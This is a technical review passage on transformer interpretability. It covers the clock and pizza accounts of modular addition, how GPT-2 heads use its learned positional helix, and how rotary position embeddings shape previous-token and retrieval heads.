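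Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a similar pattern with a topological test, which counted the connected pieces, loops and enclosed cavities in each group's pre-activations. A disc has one piece and no loops, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and a cavity. Across 100 random seeds for each type of network, the first layer mostly formed a disc in networks with either kind of attention and a torus in those with side-by-side embeddings. The representations moved towards a circle in later layers and in the logits. The test classified some logits as discs, but it had missed a small hole in every case the researchers checked by hand.

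These comparisons do not reproduce the conditions under which Zhong and colleagues saw the transition. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used much weaker weight decay, and their learning rates and weight decay differed between the two kinds of attention. The analysis of the released clock avoids this problem but covers only one frequency of one network. McCracken and colleagues provide broader support, finding that sums of simple waves fit first-layer pre-activations well across a wide range of learning rates and weight decay.

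This finding is compatible with the work of Nanda and colleagues, who described the neurons of the original clock with products of waves. They fitted the neurons' outputs, whereas McCracken and colleagues fitted the inputs, and ReLU creates products when it cuts off a sum of two waves.

### What the older measures detect

The two measures separated the two kinds of attention even though both lead to discs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated both measures for their own networks, using every combination of a, b and c instead of a sample of 100. The networks that add their embeddings and those that place them side by side fell at nearly opposite extremes, although neither kind has any attention. The researchers conclude that the measures detect whether neurons respond to the two numbers at the same phase.

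Each neuron responds more strongly to some values of a − b than to others. Unequal phases make these differences average out across neurons, so the right answer's logit depends less on a − b and distance irrelevance rises. A neuron with unequal phases also contributes gradients in different directions for the two embeddings, so gradient symmetricity falls. In the limit of a very wide ReLU layer with unrelated phases, the cosine between the gradients averages to zero, as it does for the clock formula. We therefore can't conclude from low gradient symmetricity that attention multiplies anything.

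Networks with constant attention can also produce unequal phases through the copy of b's vector that bypasses the heads, but less easily. Networks with ordinary attention covered a wide range between the two extremes.

In the same data, the two kinds of attention differ more than the paper's main conclusion suggests. The table gives a statistical distance between the distributions for each pair of network types, where zero means the distributions are identical.

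| Network types compared | Where neurons peak | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| Added embeddings and ordinary attention | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Side-by-side embeddings and constant attention | 0.20 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| Side-by-side embeddings and ordinary attention | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.10 |
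| Added and side-by-side embeddings | 0.29 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

The two kinds of attention are the closest pair in every column. But their distance on gradient symmetricity is 0.78, which is more than half the distance between the two extremes, and the paper labels this a "very strong difference". An appendix concludes from these figures that neither kind of attention performs vector addition, which seems to conflict with the main text, where both learn the vector-addition disc. A fair reading is that the networks have similar first layers but do not respond identically to changes in their embeddings.

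### Why a good fit cannot decide

One could classify a network without examining its neurons, by comparing how well the two formulas fit its logits. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, tested this on artificial logits that follow one formula exactly. The clock formula explained 81% of the variance in the pizza logits, and vice versa.

The figure follows from the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, the only difference between the formulas. Over all pairs, this factor averages 2/π and its square averages ½. The share of variance that either formula explains in the other is therefore

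(2/π)² / ½ = 8/π² ≈ 0.81.

Even a much better fit can mislead, as the clock-like logits of Yip and colleagues' constant-attention network show.

Sager and colleagues suggest a more sensitive test, in which they fit the clock formula first and then measure how much more variance the pizza formula explains. For artificial pizza logits, it explains another 0.19, which is all the variance the clock formula missed. For their trained networks, it added at most 0.0012, about as much as it adds for random noise. The networks' distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990, close to what random variation would give with their modulus of 31. Sager and colleagues conclude that none of their networks used the pizza algorithm.

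The networks that Sager and colleagues trained had no attention, however. They were ReLU networks with two hidden layers, and they received the two numbers side by side, the arrangement that produces a torus. Every one of them would count as a clock by Zhong and colleagues' threshold of 0.6, though none could have multiplied the inputs through attention. For most of the training methods, the clock formula explained only about 40% to 70% of the variance in the logits, but it was enough to identify the right answers in the networks where Sager and colleagues tested it alone.

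### One abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues describe clocks, pizzas and networks without attention as versions of one procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By the exact theorem, if a modulus is a product of factors with no common divisor, the remainders for those factors determine the answer. For the 12-hour dial, the factors are 3 and 4, and the sum 10 + 3 leaves remainder 1 when divided by either. The hours 1, 4, 7 and 10 leave remainder 1 when divided by 3, and the hours 1, 5 and 9 do when divided by 4. Only 1 is in both lists, so the answer is 1.

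Circles can represent these remainders directly. On the dial, a circle of frequency 4 has three points, one for each remainder modulo 3, and a circle of frequency 3 has four, one for each remainder modulo 4. A network with both circles could select the answer by finding the hour that has the right remainder on each. Hours that share a remainder, such as 1, 4, 7 and 10, form a set called a coset.

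A prime modulus has no such factors, so McCracken and colleagues replace cosets with approximate cosets, sets of numbers that are close together on one of the network's circles. With p = 59 and frequency 17, neighbouring points on the circle differ by 7. A neuron that raises the score for the answer 20 therefore also raises the scores for 13 and 27 and, to a lesser extent, 6 and 34. A neuron of another frequency raises the scores for a different set of numbers around 20. The total score is highest for the number that all the sets share. In their abstract algorithm, the number of randomly chosen frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and each neuron marks an approximate coset that contains the answer.

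McCracken and colleagues expected networks to implement the exact theorem when the modulus had suitable factors. When the modulus was 66, networks did prefer frequencies that share a factor with it, but they often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that gave no exact cosets. The neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved in much the same way. This is evidence for a common pattern, although the resemblance to the theorem is loose when the modulus is prime. Each remainder in the theorem leaves several answers possible, whereas every circle with a prime modulus already has a separate point for each answer, and the extra circles serve to widen the margin.

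The abstract algorithm is compatible with the distinction between clocks and pizzas. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of connections level by level, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They say that very different circuits could compute the features the algorithm needs. Clocks and pizzas also have the same readout by definition, so finding that both combine several circles into one answer does not show where either gets its products.

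He and colleagues give another description, in which the network's output approximates a "flawed indicator function". An ideal indicator would be high for the right answer and equally low for every other answer. If squaring neurons add the embeddings and use every frequency equally, their formula gives a peak at a + b and two false peaks, half as high, at 2a and 2b. With a modulus of 23, the sum 10 + 3 has its main peak at 13 and false peaks at 20 and 6. An exact clock would have only the peak at 13. The false peaks come from the pizza's extra factor, so two networks that run the same abstract algorithm can still produce different logits.

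### Does attention multiply?

The remaining disagreement depends partly on what counts as a clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues require the vector leaving the attention layer to be at the angle of the sum already. They follow Zhong and colleagues, whose clock relies on attention to do the multiplication. The original network does not meet that definition, because its attention heads supply only a few of the products and its ReLU neurons supply the rest. Showing that attention does not form the sum therefore refutes Zhong and colleagues' version of the clock but leaves most of the original account intact.

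Even with learned attention, the MLP can do all of the multiplication. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences that assign numbers to letters and then ask for a sum modulo 59, such as b + 19 after b is set to 17. The attention heads copy the two numbers, and the input to the MLP is almost exactly the plain sum of what they copy. When Exoo and colleagues fed that sum directly into the MLP and discarded the rest of the network, the MLP still got 99.94% of all pairs right. The pre-activations also matched the formula for simple neurons.

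Exoo and colleagues do not classify the network as a clock or a pizza, but its structure implies a pizza. The model has no biases, and a neuron that reads only the sum of two copied vectors must read both numbers at the same phase. The evidence comes from one training run, on a task where attention already has to look up letters. A network that only has to add may be freer to use attention in other ways.

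There is some sign that such networks do. In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few first-layer neurons in their networks with ordinary attention combine simple waves with a wave that depends on the sum a + b. They describe attention as too weak a nonlinearity to give all the neurons of a frequency this form. This agrees with what Nanda and colleagues found in the attention heads, and it could account for part of the gap in gradient symmetricity. Zhong and colleagues also allowed for hybrids, in which some circles work as clocks and others as pizzas.

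Strong evidence indicates that first-layer neurons in these networks mostly receive sums of simple waves, whichever kind of attention the network has, and that ReLU supplies most of the products. No network described here forms the angle of the sum on all its circles before the MLP. The two measures do change sharply at the boundary Zhong and colleagues found, but a change in how closely the neurons' phases agree, perhaps with some contribution from attention, explains this better than a switch from averaging to multiplying. The networks without circular embeddings remain largely unexplained.

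It is still unclear how much the products from attention contribute to the answers. McCracken and colleagues replaced the first-layer neurons of transformers with fitted simple waves, which contain no such products, and accuracy held up across a large range of training settings. But a network with several circles can lose much of its margin and still choose the right answer, so accuracy could miss the products' contribution. A better test would remove only the product terms from the pre-activations of a network with ordinary attention, one frequency at a time, and record the change in the logits. If attention only delivers the two numbers, the right answer's margin should barely change on any circle. If it also multiplies, the margin should shrink on the circles whose heads have wave-shaped attention patterns, which in Nanda and colleagues' network would be those of frequencies 35 and 52.

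## How heads read learned positional helices

Modular addition combines two points on a circle into a third. Attention heads often do something simpler, comparing two points and responding to the distance between them. A language model has to do this to identify which word came just before another, because a head's scores depend on the vectors it compares, not on their order. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) supplies the order through learned positional vectors.

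### The shape of the curve

GPT-2 small has 1,024 positional vectors of 768 entries each. About 90% of the variance among them lies in three dimensions, where they form a helix. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* credits Adam Yedidia with finding this helix and shows a similar one in a transformer with two layers and no MLPs. Of nine GPT-2 models trained by OpenAI and Stanford, all but GPT-2 XL, the largest, have a clear helix. The first hundred or so positions stray from the curve, and the first and last vectors are outliers. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, suspect that the last vector is undertrained, because GPT-2 never had to predict a 1,025th token.

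The curve persists after the first layer. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong (2024) averaged GPT-2's activations at each position over 6,400 texts and subtracted the overall mean to isolate the part that depends only on position. In almost every layer, this part forms a smooth, often spiral curve. The ten lowest frequencies, which complete at most five cycles over the whole sequence, account for 99.7% of the structure in the similarities between positions. In a small transformer they trained on written additions, the same frequencies account for only about half of this structure, so the smoothness seems to come from language data.

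Across GPT-2's layers, the part of the representation that encodes position also stays nearly orthogonal to the part that depends on the text. Their cosine similarity averages about 0.05, half the baseline Song and Zhong give for random vectors. The strongest positional directions are concentrated in about 40 of the 768 coordinates, and the token embeddings hardly use those 40. Adding the two vectors is therefore close to storing them in separate coordinates, so a head can read one with little interference from the other.

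A score between two such sums has four main terms. One compares content with content, two mix content and position, and the fourth, p_i W_QK p_jᵀ, compares the query's position i with the key's position j.

### Rotation as a shift

Suppose that the positions lie on a circle, with p_i = (cos wi, sin wi), and that the query-key matrix rotates each key forward by s steps. It turns p_j into p_{j+s}, and the dot product with p_i is

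cos wi cos w(j+s) + sin wi sin w(j+s) = cos w(i−j−s).

The score is highest for the token s places back, where j = i − s. It depends only on the distance i − j, so the same matrix works from every position in the text. The first transformers used fixed waves instead of learned vectors, and both parts of the argument hold exactly for those waves. *CAPE* (2021) shows that one linear map moves any position's vector by a given number of places, and *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) reports that the dot product of two such vectors (the case s = 0) depends only on the distance between their positions.

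A learned matrix need not be a rotation. Any two-by-two matrix is the sum of a scaled rotation and a scaled reflection, and the reflection adds a term of the form cos(w(i+j) − ψ) to the attention score. This term changes as the query moves through the text, even when its distance from the key stays the same. So if a head reads a single circle and responds only to distance, its learned matrix must have almost no reflection component.

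A straight-line code can't do the same job. If p_j = a + jb for fixed vectors a and b, then for any given query the score is a constant plus a multiple of j. It is highest at one end of the text, and no choice of weights can make it peak at the token three places back. A peak in the middle requires a curve, and a linear map keeps a line straight. Normalization complicates this slightly, because it bends the line into an arc. A line can still favour recent tokens. If the score rises by ln 2 with each position, softmax halves the weight with each step back, wherever the query is.

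### A previous-token head in numbers

A previous-token head attends mainly to the token just before the current one. On a circle with a period of 100 tokens, each step is 3.6°. For a query at position 200 with s = 1, token 199 scores 1, while tokens 198 and 200 score 0.998. Even if large weights multiply all the scores by 50, token 199 gets only 10% more attention than either of them. Token 99, exactly one turn earlier, gets the same score as token 199.

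Adding circles with shorter periods sharpens the peak. With two more circles, of periods 30 and 7, token 199 scores 3 and its neighbours score 2.60, a lead about 200 times as large as with one circle. Some distant tokens still come close, such as token 108 with 2.82. The straight direction of a helix can separate them from token 199. If it adds 0.01 to the score per position, token 108 falls behind by a further 0.91, while the gap between token 199 and its neighbours changes by only 0.01.

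However, GPT-2's curve consists mostly of slow waves. On a slow circle, a head does better using the wave's slope than its peak, because the wave is nearly flat at the peak and steepest a quarter of a turn away. The table compares the two methods on the circle with a period of 100.

| Token | Peak on the previous token (s = 1) | Peak 25 tokens ahead (s = −25) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (current) | 0.998 | 0.000 |
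| 199 (previous) | 1.000 | −0.063 |
| 198 | 0.998 | −0.125 |
| 197 | 0.992 | −0.187 |

With the same multiplier of 50, the second method gives token 199 about 23 times as much attention as token 198. The tokens near the peak come after the current token, so GPT-2's causal mask prevents a head from attending to them. The remaining problems are that the circle has another peak 75 tokens back, which the straight direction has to suppress, and that the current token scores higher than the previous one.

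One of GPT-2 small's previous-token heads, head 2 in layer 2 (counting both from zero), works this way. Its raw scores rise towards later tokens, including the masked ones. It also gives a lower score to any token that matches the current one. This lowers the current token's own score, so the previous token scores highest among the unmasked tokens. When a word occurs twice in a row, the head suppresses the previous token too. The head picks out the previous token only approximately, since the second most favoured distance gets a third as much attention.

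### Evidence that heads respond to distance

Kamoda and colleagues derived the positional part of GPT-2's first attention layer from the weights alone. As in the worked example, the positional score is the sum of a wave and a slope. The wave comes from comparing the query's position with the key's. It oscillates with the key's position and is high near the query. The slope comes from the constant vector that GPT-2 adds to every query, and it rises almost linearly with the key's position. After softmax, attention concentrates on nearby tokens and the distant waves almost vanish. For head 7, this prediction resembles the attention they measured on web text from position 500. The prediction doesn't resemble head 1's measured attention, because that head responds mainly to tokens identical to the current one.

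Song and Zhong split the attention scores of later heads in a similar way. Attention to neighbouring tokens comes from the position–position term, and attention to repeated tokens comes from the content–content term. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the position–position term is highest at the current token for over 80% of query positions. Because the curve is smooth, nearby tokens then score highly too.

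A head's positional kernel is the attention pattern it would produce from position alone, if every token had the same content. Averaging the head's keys at each position over about 500 texts gives a usable estimate. GPT-2 small's kernels either drop off within a few tokens, decay slowly, or are nearly uniform. The first layer has three heads of the first kind, seven of the second and two of the third. The kernels barely depend on the query's content, and those that drop off within a few tokens keep their shape as the query moves along the text.

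Rotation would produce a kernel that moves with the query, but such a kernel is weak evidence for rotation, because a score that rises linearly with position also produces a decaying kernel that moves with the query, without a circle. The undulating term that Kamoda and colleagues found is more specific evidence, but they showed it mainly in plots of individual heads and did not test whether the matrices are close to rotations.

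### Averaging the positional vectors

Moderately blurring GPT-2 small's positional vectors barely affects its previous-token heads. Averaging the rows of the positional matrix in consecutive groups of ten gives ten neighbouring positions the same vector, so rotating that vector can't distinguish them. But the main previous-token heads (head 2 in layer 2, head 3 in layer 3 and head 11 in layer 4) attend almost exactly as before. The output hardly changes either. Asked to repeat "apple orange" after a series of similar examples, the model still gives "apple" a probability of over 99% as the first word, and it switches to "orange" when the order is reversed. Groups of five or twenty are also harmless, and performance starts to break down only with groups of 50 to 100. The evidence consists of a few prompts and attention plots, but it is hard to reconcile with heads that compare the original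 positional vectors to locate the previous token on the helix.

The causal mask offers another source of information about order, because each token can attend to one more token than its predecessor. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) identifies three heads in layers 1 and 2 of GPT-2 that use their attention to the first token to write absolute position into about three directions of the residual stream. Softmax divides attention among all available tokens, so the first token's share changes at every step, even among positions whose vectors are identical. If the first token attracts as much attention as 100 ordinary tokens combined, its share is 50% at position 100, 49.8% at 101 and 47.6% at 110.

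Giving the model a single token repeated 1,024 times and subtracting the average activation at each layer isolates the positional information that later heads receive. By layer 2, this information still forms a helix in a three-dimensional subspace within about 10° of the original one, but the helix takes a different path through that subspace. Averaging this rebuilt curve in groups of ten positions just before layer 2 badly disrupts the previous-token head there. That head therefore needs fine positional detail, which the early layers presumably restored in the first experiment.

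Head 11 in layer 4 is by far the most precise of the previous-token heads, giving the second most favoured distance only 1% as much attention as the previous token. Averaging the rebuilt curve just before layer 4 does it little harm. It seems to rely on what the earlier, less precise previous-token heads have written. When every fifth token is blocked from attending to the token before it in layers 0 to 3, the head's pattern breaks down, even though the positional matrix is intact. This shows that the head depends on earlier attention, but it doesn't show which kind, because the intervention disables both the early previous-token heads and any heads that spread their attention evenly.

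Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) also found that later layers use a rewritten signal. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, they studied why so many heads attend to the first token. When they swapped the first two tokens' original positional vectors after the first layer, attention to the first position stayed at 99% of its usual level, but it fell to 6% when they swapped the versions transformed by the first MLP. The first position is an outlier, so the result may not hold for the rest of the helix.

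Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how much the directions each head reads overlap with the positional matrix. In GPT-2 small, heads in layers 1 and 2 overlap with it more than chance would predict. Almost all other heads, including those in layer 0, overlap with it less than chance would predict. The measure averages over everything a head reads, so a head can score low and still use position through a few directions. The layer 0 result therefore need not conflict with the positional scores that Kamoda and colleagues found in that layer.

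Wang also deleted the positional matrix's two strongest directions from the residual stream at every layer, then measured each model's ability to copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a token, which normally relies on previous-token heads. The deletion reduced this ability by 31% in GPT-2 small and by only about 2% in the medium and large versions. In all three models, other directions must carry enough information about order to preserve most of the copying ability.

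## How rotary position embeddings rotate queries and keys

GPT-2's attention heads get token order from a learned helix in the residual stream. Most current open language models instead use rotary position embedding, which Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for large models, and the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families all use it. These models add no positional vector to the token's embedding. Each head computes its queries and keys as usual, and the architecture then rotates them by angles proportional to their positions before taking the dot product.

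### Why the score depends only on distance

The scheme splits a head's query and key into pairs of coordinates, so that each pair is a point in a plane. In one of these planes, let the query at position m have length |q| and angle α, and let the key at position n have length |k| and angle β. The rotation adds mθ to the query's angle and nθ to the key's, where θ is a fixed number of radians per token. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so this pair contributes

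|q| |k| cos((β + nθ) − (α + mθ))

= |q| |k| cos((n − m)θ + β − α).

The positions now appear only as the difference n − m. The head's full score is the sum of these terms over all pairs, so for a given query and key it depends on their positions only through n − m. *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021), an early application to speech, treats each pair as a complex number. Rotating a pair at position m then means multiplying it by e^(imθ), and each pair's term in the score is the real part of q k* e^(i(m−n)θ), where k* is the complex conjugate of k.

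GPT-2's heads have to learn any such rotation, whereas a rotary model's architecture provides an exact one. For each pair, training only has to set the lengths |q| and |k|, which determine how strongly the pair affects the attention score, and the relative phase β − α, which determines the distance at which its contribution peaks.

The rotated queries trace a circle in each plane as the position increases, but these circles exist only inside the head, between the rotation and the dot product. The architecture does not rotate the value vectors, which the head copies. Position therefore affects which tokens the head copies from, but the rotation adds no position encoding to what the head writes to the residual stream.

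### The ladder of frequencies

The pairs rotate at different speeds. If a head has d coordinates, pair i turns by

θ_i = base^(−2i/d)

radians per token, with i running from 0 to d/2 − 1. The literature calls θ_i the pair's frequency. It corresponds to the angle w in the earlier formulas, not to the number of turns k. The first pair always turns by one radian per token, whatever the base, and a larger base slows down all the others. Llama 2 (7B) uses a base of 10,000 and Llama 3.1 (8B) uses 500,000, both with heads of 128 coordinates. These settings give the following wavelengths, in tokens per full turn:

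| Pair | Base 10,000 | Base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 63 | 167 |
| 32 | 628 | 4,443 |
| 48 | 6,283 | 118,000 |
| 63 (slowest) | 54,400 | 2,560,000 |

With a base of 10,000, some pairs of dimensions in a head turn several times within a sentence, while others hardly turn over a whole chapter.

### A head that looks one token back

The fastest pair rotates by θ = 1 radian per position. Suppose that before rotation every query is at angle 0 and every key is at 1 radian, all with length 1. After rotation, the query at position m is at angle m and the key at position n is at angle n + 1, so they line up when n = m − 1. The score for a token r positions back is cos(r − 1).

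The previous token scores 1, while the current token and the token two places back each score 0.54. If the weights multiply these scores by 10, softmax gives the previous token about 99 times as much attention as either of the others. This peak is far sharper than a slow circle can produce.

The fast pair's weakness is that its scores nearly repeat every 6.28 tokens. The token seven places back scores 0.96, and the token 45 places back scores 0.9998, because 44 radians is almost exactly seven turns. A second pair with θ = 0.1 and a relative phase of 0.1 radians also peaks one token back, and adds cos(0.1(r − 1)):

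| Tokens back | θ = 1 | θ = 0.1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current) | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 1 (previous) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.79 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.31 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

With the same multiplier of 10, the previous token now gets 8.5 times as much attention as the token seven places back, up from 1.5 times. The token 64 places back still gets nearly as much attention as the previous token, because at that distance the two pairs have made almost exactly ten turns and one turn, respectively. A third pair with θ = 0.01 would lower that token's score to 2.79, while the previous token would score 3.

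Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, proved that the construction works for any distance r. The required key is the query with each pair turned through the angle that the pair covers in r tokens. No other distance gives exactly the same score as r, because a nonzero whole number of radians is never a whole number of turns. With large enough weights, a head can then give the previous token arbitrarily close to all of its attention, up to any fixed text length. A head without any positional encoding can't do this, because if a text repeats a single token and the head receives the same vector at every position, all its scores are equal.

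This result undermines a common explanation of why the scheme is useful, which is Su and colleagues' argument that it makes attention fade with distance. Attention does fade, roughly, when queries and keys point the same way before rotation. But a query and key that start out misaligned can become aligned as the distance grows, and Barbero and colleagues showed that for random queries and keys the expected score is zero at every distance.

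### How trained heads set the phase

The worked example assumes that every token produces the same query and the same key. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that this is nearly true in heads that attend at a fixed distance. In Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B, the unrotated queries of such a head point in almost the same direction for every token, and so do its unrotated keys. The attention score is therefore a sum of cosines of the distance between two tokens, with amplitudes and phases that hardly depend on which tokens they are. The heads keep their pattern on random prompts, which supports this account. The directions barely vary because token embeddings lie roughly on a cone, and the head's query and key matrices project them onto its axis. In Qwen2.5-7B, some of these heads attend most strongly zero, one or two tokens back, and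 others more than 500 tokens back.

The relative phase also makes a prediction that researchers can test. By the usual identity,

cos(r − 1) = 0.54 cos r + 0.84 sin r.

Without the sine term, the score is 0.54 cos r, which is highest at the current token, so the head would no longer attend most to the previous one. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, removed the corresponding terms from one head at a time in three trained models and measured the loss on repeated random sequences, which tests the copying that relies on previous-token heads. In each model, the most damaging removal was in one of the two heads with the highest previous-token scores. It raised the loss from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410m, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama-3-8B. For between 92% and 99% of heads, the removal had almost no effect.

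Trained heads can therefore depend heavily on the sine terms, but a model can learn to do without them. Li also trained two-layer models from scratch with a penalty that drove these terms to zero. Previous-token heads still formed, but took about 1.4 times as many training steps. Their scores were sums of cosines alone and still peaked one token back. The token one ahead would score just as high, but the causal mask hides it.

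Li's evidence from the weights is harder to interpret. A matrix that rotates vectors has complex eigenvalues, so Li measured how much of each query-key matrix's eigenvalue spectrum is imaginary and ranked the heads in each model by this measure. In each of three rotary models, the median rank of the five strongest previous-token heads was between the 79th and 89th percentiles. In four models with other positional schemes, including GPT-2 small, it was between the 14th and 26th. This is some evidence that GPT-2's previous-token heads don't work by rotating the helix, but the measure covers the whole matrix and could miss a rotation confined to a few positional dimensions.

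Li added summaries of each head's rotary phases as statistical controls to test whether the measure reflects the rotary pairs. These controls accounted for 61% of the measure's remaining association with previous-token behaviour in Pythia-410m and 38% in Pythia-1.4B. But when Li scrambled the pairing, so that coordinates had the wrong partners and frequencies, the controls still accounted for 31% to 38% on average. Pythia rotates only a quarter of each head's coordinates, and much of the association seems to depend on which coordinates belong to that quarter. The true pairing's additional contribution was marginal in the smaller model and not statistically significant in the larger one. The deletion experiments are much better evidence that individual heads use their phases.

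### Fast pairs for position, slow pairs for content

A previous-token head needs its score to change sharply from one token to the next, while a head that attends to a particular word needs a score that stays the same wherever the word is. Slow pairs come close to providing that constant score.

Barbero and colleagues looked for this division in Gemma 7B, whose heads have 128 pairs. The product of a pair's query length and key length is the most it can add to a score, so they used average lengths to estimate how much each frequency matters. The slowest pairs had by far the greatest lengths in every layer. Fast pairs mattered mainly in the first and last layers. Two first-layer heads used them the most noticeably, one attending to the current token and the other to the previous token. Another head attends to an apostrophe only when it is the previous token, and otherwise attends to the start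 of the text. Barbero and colleagues suggest that this head uses fast pairs to detect the apostrophe's position and a band of slow pairs to attend to the start of the text otherwise.

The link between slow pairs and content was partly a conjecture in *Round and Round We Go!*. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues made the link more precise in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) by defining two ways a head can behave. For a given input, a head acts positionally if rearranging the earlier tokens leaves the score at each position unchanged, and symbolically if each token keeps its score wherever it moves.

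A head can act both positionally and symbolically only if it gives every earlier token the same score. Suppose token A is at position 1 and token B is at position 2. If B moved to position 1, a head that acts positionally would give it A's score, and a head that acts symbolically would give it the same score as before. A head that does both must therefore already give A and B equal scores. Urrutia and colleagues proved an approximate version, in which the variance of a head's scores is bounded by how far the head departs from purely positional and purely symbolic behavior.

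They also proved limits on what each kind of head can do alone, in a model with one layer and one head:

- In the index task, the input is a list of symbols followed by a number j, and the model has to output the symbol at position j. A head that acts symbolically can't do this. A positional head can, with a single rotation speed, if the whole list spans no more than one turn.
- In the retrieval task, the model has to find the one earlier item that contains a given symbol. A positional head can't do this, but a symbolic head without any rotation can.
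- If the symbol occurs more than once and the model has to return the last occurrence, neither pure kind is enough. A head with two rotation speeds, one of them zero, can solve the task. The unrotated coordinates can match the symbol while the slowly rotating ones favour the later copy.

The limits on positional heads assume that no MLP follows the head, since an MLP can override what attention selects. We can infer little from them about what a deep model can do as a whole, but they explain why a model would need both kinds of head.

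Urrutia and colleagues measured the two behaviours in Gemma-2-2b by giving it a list of 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red" and asking about one of the names. They swapped blocks of text and checked whether attention stayed in place (positional) or moved with the words (symbolic). Early layers were mostly positional and later layers mostly symbolic. When they analysed each frequency separately, slowly rotating pairs acted symbolically and moderately fast pairs acted positionally. Models from the Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families gave similar results.

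The fastest pairs were an exception. They scored highly on both measures, which by the theorem means nearly uniform attention. This seems to conflict with Barbero and colleagues' finding that the fastest pairs produce the sharpest positional patterns. Averaging may explain some of the difference, because Urrutia and colleagues averaged attention over each block before comparing. The effect of a pair that completes a turn every six or seven tokens largely averages out over a sentence-length block, even if the pair helps a head pick out one token within the block.

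### Retrieval heads and the choice of base

Even slow pairs rotate, which becomes a problem in long texts. With a base of 10,000, the slowest pair completes a half-turn after about 27,000 tokens. At that distance, a key that would match the query perfectly at short range gets a negative score from this pair. Barbero and colleagues proved that a head with a single rotation frequency can't reliably attend to a chosen token by its content once the text is long enough. Over the 128,000 tokens that Llama 3 can read, the slowest pair would make more than two turns with a base of 10,000, but turns only 18° with a base of 500,000. Barbero and colleagues suggest that this slower rotation is why larger bases help with long texts.

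They also tried leaving the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated. In 2-billion-parameter Gemma models trained from scratch, this lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 4.463 to 4.441 on Wikipedia text and from 6.443 to 6.442 on a second dataset. These gains are too small to be much evidence for the theory, especially since leaving the fastest quarter unrotated also lowered perplexity slightly on Wikipedia text, to 4.459, though it raised it on the other dataset. The texts were at most 8,000 tokens long, too short to test whether the change solves the problem it is meant to solve.

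In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) tested the role of slow pairs more directly. Retrieval heads copy needed information from far back in the text. Bayram hid a random five-character passphrase in a long passage and identified the heads that attended most to it when the model had to repeat it. In OLMo-2-7B, disabling the 87 heads found this way reduced recall from 100% to zero, while disabling 87 other heads chosen at random had no effect.

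Bayram then set some of the 128 query coordinates to zero in the 30 strongest retrieval heads, with texts of 4,096 tokens:

| Coordinates zeroed per head | Recall without the slowest | Recall without random ones |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.5% | 100% |
| 16 | 88.5% | 100% |
| 32 | 17.5% | 98% |
| 48 | 11.5% | 87% |

Zeroing the 16 fastest coordinates did no harm, and neither did zeroing the 16 slowest in other heads from the same layers. With OLMo-2's base of 500,000, the 16 pairs formed by the 32 slowest coordinates rotate by at most 12.5° over the whole text. They barely rotate in this task, as one would expect of pairs that match content regardless of distance.

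The same study casts doubt on using size to judge a pair's importance. Bayram ranked coordinates by the size of their weights in the query matrix and found that zeroing the top 16 left recall at 100%. Barbero and colleagues measured the lengths of the queries and keys themselves, so this result doesn't refute their analysis, but those lengths only set an upper limit on how much a pair can contribute to a score.

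Slow pairs mattered in all five models that Bayram tested this way, but the size of the effect is hard to compare between models. In Mistral-7B, zeroing them in 31% of the detected retrieval heads lowered recall by only 0.5 percentage points, while zeroing them in all of these heads lowered it by 69 points. A study that intervened on too few heads would therefore have missed the effect. Slow pairs also aren't used only for retrieval. In Qwen2.5-7B, the intervention raised perplexity on ordinary text by 10%, compared with 0.9% in OLMo-2.

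A larger base changes the rotations, but retrieval heads still form in models that use one. Bayram found 42 retrieval heads in Llama 2 with a base of 10,000, 47 in Llama 3.1 with 500,000 and 59 in Qwen2.5 with 1,000,000. These models also differ in training data and architecture. Factors other than the base clearly matter, since OLMo-2 had 87 retrieval heads with the same base as Llama 3.1.

### Different frequencies for different heads

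Using the same set of frequencies for every head is a compromise, because heads do different jobs. Wang and colleagues trained a one-head model to detect whether a marked token was inside a window of a given width. The head used only a few of its pairs of dimensions, and it used slower-rotating pairs for wider windows. They then let every head in larger language models learn its own frequencies, along with a factor that adjusts how sharply it attends in long texts. Across four models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, average accuracy on seven language benchmarks was 0.91 percentage points higher than with the standard scheme. Deeper layers learned slower rotations.

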